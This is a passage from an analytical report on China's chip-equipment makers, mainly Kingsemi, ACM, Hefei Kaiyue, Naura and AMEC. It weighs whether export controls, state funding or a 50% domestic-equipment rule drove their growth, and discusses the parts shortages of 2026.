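Kingsemi's revenue grew 11% in 2025, compared with an average of 30.5% for Chinese toolmakers. The company attributes the growth mainly to chemical cleaning and bonding machines rather than coater/developers. Its earnings fell, and it would have made a loss without 99 million yuan in government grants. Kingsemi attributes the fall to a larger payroll, smaller grants and write-downs on products it had priced low to win customers.

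Kingsemi's orders look stronger than its revenue. China's leading makers of logic, memory and power chips ordered its front-end coater/developers in 2025, and customers' advance payments for all products rose by 53% to 688 million yuan. Inventories reached 2.37 billion yuan, more than a year's revenue, mainly because Kingsemi had shipped more machines that it could not yet book as sales. Some of those orders probably contributed to the 26% rise in revenue in the first half of 2026. Even so, Kingsemi says it aims to gain share faster in chemical cleaning and advanced packaging.

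### ACM Research and Hefei Kaiyue

Kingsemi now has domestic competition. In August 2025, 葛 called it China's only supplier of front-end coater/developers for volume production, but by April 2026 Kingsemi described itself as one of the few.

ACM Research, best known for cleaning machines, shipped its first KrF track to a leading Chinese logic fab in September 2025. It based the machine on an earlier ArF design that had passed process tests on a demonstration line with a Chinese customer in late 2024, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *ACM Research delivers first Ultra Lith KrF track system*. The company's product page, *Track Systems*, lists mature chips such as gallium nitride and silicon carbide power devices as uses for KrF.

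The shipment does not show that the fab has accepted the KrF machine for production. Two months later, ACM delivered a display panel maker a tool that hardens resist with ultraviolet light. 3D InCites' *ACM Research Delivers Advanced Ultra Lith BK Photoresist Hardening Tool* (2025) quotes ACM's chief executive, David Wang, calling that delivery the "first customer deployment of our Track series", so the KrF machine was probably still on trial.

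Hefei Kaiyue, which began in 2016 as an equipment maintenance business, delivered its Rubi 3 track to a large Chinese memory maker in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Hefei Kaiyue Deploys Flagship 12-Inch Coater-Developer to Advance Lithography Self-Reliance* (2026) gives the machine's peak speed as 300 wafers an hour and lists i-line, KrF, dry ArF and immersion among its uses. These are design specifications that the customer has yet to confirm on a working line.

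### Naura's takeover

Naura took control of Kingsemi on 23 June 2025. Kingsemi's annual report gives the full sequence, although Yicai Global dates the takeover to May 2026. On 10 March 2025 Naura agreed to buy 9.49% of the company from a Shenyang investor, for 1.69 billion yuan according to TrendForce's *China’s Chip Equipment Giant Naura Tech Acquires Stake in Kingsemi* (2025). On 31 March it agreed to buy another 8.41% from a subsidiary of the Shenyang Institute of Automation, which sold its entire holding in the company it had helped to found. The first block of shares changed hands on 29 May and the second on 23 June. Shareholders also elected five Naura nominees to the nine-member board on 23 June, which gave Naura control with less than 18% of the shares.

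Naura had a wide range of front-end machines but no coater/developer. With Kingsemi's, it can now offer a fab more of the lithography and etching sequence as a package and adjust the machines to work together. Kingsemi gains access to a much larger company's customers, suppliers and engineers. Its new chairman is a senior vice-president of Naura, and its new chief executive previously worked in Naura's CVD business.

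Two of Kingsemi's five largest customers in 2025 were related parties, both new to the top five, and together they accounted for 17% of sales. Kingsemi does not name them, but companies controlled by Naura's state-owned parent, Beijing Electronics Holding, would count as related parties. The takeover may therefore have brought in new orders, or it may only have changed how Kingsemi classifies existing contacts.

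### Why the gap is wider than in etching

Technical difficulty explains much of the gap. Kingsemi rates its coater/developers for chip packaging as equal to those of leading foreign companies, but its front-end ones as only partly equal. The hard part is meeting front-end demands for thinner films, finer lines and a fast connection to a scanner, not spinning liquid onto a wafer. Kingsemi is also still looking for Chinese replacements for imported robots, pumps and hot plates.

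Kingsemi has progressed much more slowly in coater/developers than in cleaning, although the two businesses have shared many engineers and customers. It launched a physical cleaning machine for front-end fabs in 2018, and within two years customers were using it as a main production tool. Kingsemi attributes the difference to cleaning machines being more standardised, whereas a coater/developer has to suit each customer's resist, process and scanner.

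European and Japanese companies hold almost the entire world market for these scanners, according to LeadLeo, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment is still testing a machine for 28 nm. Kingsemi therefore has to match equipment that ASML designs, while TEL works with ASML on new methods. Etching machines aren't paired with scanners, so AMEC can prove its machines without tying one up. Dependence on foreign scanners slows Kingsemi down but hasn't shut it out of the market, since its KrF machines are already in production. A successful Chinese scanner could help Kingsemi, because fabs would have to test it with any coater/developer, including TEL's.

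The small size of the market is a weaker explanation. In *半导体设备2025年报&2026年一季报总结*, 周 and 李 (2026) rank etching and deposition among the three most valuable kinds of front-end equipment. Kingsemi estimates the market for coater/developers and physical cleaning machines together at 10 billion yuan, which would be only about 3% of China's equipment purchases. A smaller market attracts fewer companies and less investment. But Kingsemi puts the market for chemical cleaning machines at roughly another 10 billion yuan, and Chinese suppliers already have 30% of the whole cleaning market by MIR's estimate. If market size were the main obstacle, Chinese suppliers should have struggled in cleaning too.

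Chinese fabs are under less pressure to replace TEL's coater/developers because they can still legally buy most of them. American rules cut advanced Chinese fabs off from Lam and Applied Materials, which forced them to look for other etching and deposition machines. No American company has a comparable position in coater/developers, and Japan's controls cover only tracks for EUV resist. This cannot be the whole explanation, because fabs making mature chips can also still buy many foreign etchers, and Chinese etchers have gained share anyway. But a bad etcher usually costs a fab less than a track that leaves its scanner idle, so fabs have more reason to stay with the tracks they know.

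If Japan extended its controls to all coater/developers, Kingsemi could offer proven machines for i-line and KrF layers. It would have more difficulty supplying machines for immersion lithography, which Chinese fabs need for the finest layers at 28 nm and below.

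## Did export controls or the Chinese state build these companies?

If Chinese fabs turn to Chinese machines when they can't buy foreign ones, tighter Japanese export controls would eventually help Kingsemi. Several American analysts think the existing controls have already helped Naura and AMEC in this way. Others say that the Chinese government was building up these companies long before the controls, and that the controls have made it harder for them to get parts and expertise.

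### State money and the 2015 targets

The Chinese government made self-sufficiency in chip technology a goal in its 2006 science plan. In September 2014 it set up the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase and about 204 billion in its second, which began in 2019. The third phase, which began in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($49 billion). The fund invests across the chip industry. Toolmakers have received only part of the money, mainly from the second phase, according to CSET.

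AMEC received a Big Fund investment as early as 2015. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the broad American controls, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a report by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Big Fund was also Piotech's largest shareholder when the company listed in Shanghai in 2022. Kingsemi's public backing has come mainly from outside the Big Fund. A Chinese Academy of Sciences institute helped found it, the government pays it grants, and state-backed Naura now controls it.

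In September 2015 a roadmap for the government's Made in China 2025 plan set targets for Chinese-made chip equipment. Allen lists five of them.

| Target | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the equipment for 32–90 nm | Before 2020 | Almost certainly missed: Chinese suppliers had 10% of front-end spending in 2021 |
| Half of the lithography machines for 90 nm | Before 2020 | Missed: foreign companies still supply nearly all lithography machines |
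| 30% of the equipment for 14–20 nm | Before 2025 | Probably missed: Naura's etchers reached 14 nm production only recently |
| A Chinese immersion lithography machine | Before 2025 | Still in testing |
| A Chinese EUV lithography machine | Before 2030 | At the prototype stage |

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell reach a more favourable verdict in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. They write that Chinese toolmakers beat a 30% target by reaching 35% in 2025. But the roadmap's 30% target was for equipment at 14–20 nm, while the 35% covers all installed equipment, much of it for mature chips. In 2024 Bernstein expected China to beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but thought it might miss those for equipment. After ten years of state funding, China had several capable toolmakers, but most fabs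 still preferred foreign machines.

### The 50% rule

The government has since put direct pressure on the fabs. Reuters reported in December 2025 that chipmakers seeking approval to build or expand a plant must show through their procurement tenders that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese-made (full article in Daily Sabah, *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers*, 2025). The government has not published the rule, and Reuters learned of it from three unnamed people, who said that officials usually reject applications that fall short. Officials make allowances when supplies are tight, and they relax the requirement for advanced production lines because Chinese companies cannot yet supply everything those lines need. One source said that the authorities would prefer much more than 50% and eventually want plants to use only Chinese equipment.

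The rule matters most where the export controls do not apply. A fab making mature chips can legally buy etchers from Lam or TEL, and may well prefer them, but at least half of its equipment must now be Chinese. Reuters describes the requirement as covering a plant's equipment as a whole, so a fab could meet it with Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning machines and keep TEL's coater/developers. Reuters does not say whether the half is measured by number of machines or by cost. The requirement would be much easier to meet by number, since Chinese machines are cheaper on average.

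One of the sources credited the rule with speeding up Naura's progress in etching. But the rule cannot explain much of the growth up to 2024, because officials had told chipmakers about it only in the months before the article. A fab that won approval in late 2025 would install most of its machines in 2026 or later.

### How the controls could help

Fabs were reluctant to buy Chinese equipment because an untested machine can spoil expensive wafers. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue that the export controls overcame this reluctance after decades of government pressure had failed. Fabs that relied on American machines now risked losing access to new ones, spare parts and servicing. A former Naura employee told Reuters that fabs such as SMIC had preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the restrictions of 2023 left them no choice. Chinese industry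 insiders also told Yicai Global that the controls had sped up the growth of local toolmakers.

Early orders bring a toolmaker more than money, because its engineers learn from faults that appear only in production. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, argued in its 2023 paper *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* that American companies lose customers' feedback along with their sales, while Chinese competitors gain it. ITIF wanted Washington to restrict only equipment that China could not copy soon. Naura has already learned from doing work that Lam no longer could. According to Daily Sabah, it developed electrostatic chucks, which hold wafers in place during processing, to replace worn ones in machines that Lam could no longer service.

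*The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI chips, where Huawei has gained from Nvidia's difficulties. The AI chip case is weaker evidence about toolmakers, because a fab that lost access to American etchers could often buy Japanese ones.

Many Chinese fabs seem to have replaced American tools with Chinese and third-country ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS report by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, argues that unilateral American controls led them to do so. A congressional investigation found that ASML's and TEL's revenue from Chinese customers that American firms could not freely supply more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's 2025 testimony to a congressional subcommittee, reports that the two companies' total revenue from China grew by only half. Those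 customers' share of the companies' Chinese sales must therefore have at least doubled. The controls brought TEL some of the Chinese business it is now losing.

Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, an American maker of inspection equipment, funded the report by Reinsch and colleagues. Both would benefit from its recommendations to limit further unilateral controls and encourage allies to adopt joint ones. But McGuire, who wants much stricter controls, describes the same shift towards TEL and ASML, so the funding is not a good reason to doubt the shift. The report's claim that the controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to replace American equipment needs more support.

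### How the controls could hurt

Allen, whose report had funding from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, accepts that the controls made Chinese officials and fabs keener to buy Chinese equipment, but argues that stronger demand does not give local companies the ability to build it. Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally buy critical American components and hire American experts. Washington has since cut off much of that help.

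Japanese suppliers have limited the damage. McGuire, who previously worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told the subcommittee that Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems for chip tools. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing parts, so a Chinese company that can no longer buy an American pump can often use a Japanese one. To prevent this, McGuire wants Washington to extend its restrictions to components from allied countries.

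Sales figures give a rough idea of how much losing American parts has hurt. Naura, Piotech, ACM Research's Shanghai arm and Hwatsing, which makes wafer-polishing machines, all joined the Entity List in December 2024. Their revenue grew by 24.9%, 49.1%, 13.9% and 35.6% respectively in the first half of 2026, an average of 31%. AMEC, which was not added to the list that December, grew by 34.9%. The figures come from 魏 (2026), in *净利润同比增长74%创新高，半导体设备龙头业绩分化*. One company is a poor comparison group, and the others may have stocked up on parts in advance, but the listing has not stopped them from growing.

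The stronger evidence of harm concerns Chinese chipmakers. McGuire said that China's advanced logic fabs were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by 2025. In *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which also supports the controls, points to shortages of lithography machines, advanced memory and chip-design software. None of these is a part for an etching machine. SMIC can fall behind TSMC because it lacks an EUV machine and still buy more etchers from Naura. The controls could therefore succeed against China's chipmakers while helping its toolmakers, so evidence about one group does not settle the argument about the other.

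### When the growth came

Allen's best evidence about the toolmakers is the research spending of the eight largest listed ones. It grew extremely fast from 2015, then somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the October 2022 controls had set off the boom, growth should have accelerated. Allen suggests that the companies were already spending nearly as much as they could use productively, and that the new rules made foreign help harder to get. Another explanation is that fabs were stockpiling foreign machines and needed fewer Chinese ones.

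The timing of sales better supports the other side. By MIR's measure, the Chinese share of front-end spending doubled between 2021 and 2025, and Chinese toolmakers' share of installed equipment rose by about 10 percentage points in 2025 alone. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell probably exaggerate the change by comparing 35% of installed equipment with an earlier share of 10–15%, which looks like a share of spending. Still, even a doubling is a sharp change after many years of slow progress. Allen's figures end with estimates for 2024, so they exclude the most recent gains.

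These two records are compatible if the controls affected fabs more than toolmakers. Naura and AMEC had spent years developing machines with state support. After more fabs became willing to test those machines, sales could rise even if research did not speed up.

Stockpiling helps explain why the gains came so late. Fabs rushed to buy foreign machines before new restrictions took effect, which held down Chinese toolmakers' share of the market. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they still had to put those machines into use. The end of the rush would have raised Chinese toolmakers' share even if their sales had not grown. But they also sold more in 2025, although the market was flat.

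Some fabs changed their buying long before October 2022. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to replace its American suppliers. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full time, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Allen cites. YMTC formed several partnerships with Chinese toolmakers, although no significant American controls applied to the company at the time.

Allen attributes the campaign to fear of future controls, and YMTC had good reason for that fear. In 2018 Washington restricted sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, and of American chipmaking tools to Fujian Jinhua, another memory maker. Jinhua nearly went out of business, according to McGuire. YMTC's campaign therefore suggests that American export controls encouraged the move to Chinese equipment, but that the October 2022 rules did not start it.

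The campaign did not make YMTC independent. After the restrictions of late 2022, it was reportedly laying off 10% of its workforce, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. In lithography, too, demand for Chinese equipment has exceeded what domestic suppliers can make. State-affiliated organisations placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth only about 850 million yuan in total, according to Daily Sabah. The average of about 2 million yuan per order suggests that they were buying mostly parts.

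### Easy machines and hard ones

Allen argues that technical and market complexity predicts Chinese progress better than export controls do, and the extreme cases support this. Foreign governments restrict advanced ALD machines, yet Chinese companies had hardly any of that market in 2024. The controls on advanced chipmaking barely affect testers for simple analogue and discrete chips, and Chinese companies raised their share of that market by 24 points in five years, to 69%, according to CSET.

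Between 2021 and 2025, the Chinese share of purchases in China grew much faster in etching machines than in cleaning machines. The nationality of the foreign suppliers seems to explain this better than technical difficulty or state support. The 2022 export controls shut the American leaders in etching out of advanced Chinese fabs, while Japanese makers of cleaning machines could keep selling most of their products. Difficulty does not explain the gap, because cleaning machines are generally easier to make. State support for particular companies is not an obvious explanation either, since Naura makes both kinds of machine.

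Wafer polishing, which Applied Materials dominates, seems to fit the same pattern. CSET puts China's share of the world market at 1.5% in 2022 and almost 11% in 2023, the first full year of the broad American controls. But a sevenfold rise in one year is suspiciously steep, and the figures rely heavily on companies' own reports. The difference between etching and cleaning is better evidence because it developed over four years.

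Allen also points to industries where Chinese companies succeeded without any export controls. The United States did not restrict exports of equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. Naura is one of the leading Chinese suppliers of that equipment. In electric vehicles, Tesla helped train its Chinese competitors. Its Shanghai factory buys over 95% of its parts locally, according to a Chinese state newspaper, and many of its former employees now work for Chinese carmakers.

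These cases are good evidence that free trade would not have kept Naura and AMEC weak, but they are less useful for judging how much the controls helped. A solar manufacturer takes a smaller risk with an unfamiliar machine than a fab does, because a spoiled solar cell costs far less than a nearly finished wafer of chips. The controls probably made more difference in chip equipment, where customers had been hard to win.

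### Parts shortages in 2026

Chinese toolmakers have more orders than they can quickly fill. *海外半导体设备零部件交期失控* (金融界, 2026), a market note that promotes an equipment fund, reports that Naura's results for the first half of 2026 fell short of market expectations and that the company blamed a parts shortage for limiting deliveries. *5000亿市值半导体设备龙头发半年报* (黄, 2026) doesn't mention a shortage. It lists other reasons that Naura's half-year report gives for the weak profit. Research spending rose by 29% and sales costs by 63%, new machines on trial needed expensive upgrades, and Naura gave some large customers discounts. Both accounts may be correct, since missing parts delay revenue while the other problems reduce the profit on it.

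The shortage extends beyond China. *半导体设备交期延长至1.5-2倍* (俊熹, 2026) reports that by late July, delivery times for the main machines of Applied Materials, ASML, Lam, TEL and KLA, an American maker of inspection equipment, had grown to 1.5 to 2 times their previous length. South Korean toolmakers, which are not subject to the American restrictions on Chinese companies, also face delays. One maker of deposition machines now waits ten months for parts that used to take four, and a maker of laser equipment faces a 40-month wait for a Japanese component, even if it offers to pay extra. *半导体设备关键零部件交货周期已“延长一倍以上”* (董, 2026) takes these examples from the Korean newspaper ETNews, whose industry sources blame AI demand and Japanese suppliers' reluctance to build more capacity.

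The controls probably make this shortage worse for Naura, though they did not cause it. Naura is on the Entity List, so it cannot easily turn to American suppliers when Japanese ones are late. Chinese parts are also scarce, and their makers need 12 to 18 months to add production lines, according to an estimate by the brokerage CSC Financial cited by 金融界.

Late deliveries from TEL and its foreign competitors also give Chinese fabs a reason to buy local machines, and this reason has little to do with export controls or government policy. Used foreign machines are also becoming scarce, and 김 (2026), in *中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회*, expects this to bring Chinese equipment into production lines sooner. Sales gains in 2026 are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of the controls than those of 2025. The gains may still last, because a fab that has tested and approved a Chinese etcher during the shortage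 has less reason to return to TEL when deliveries recover.
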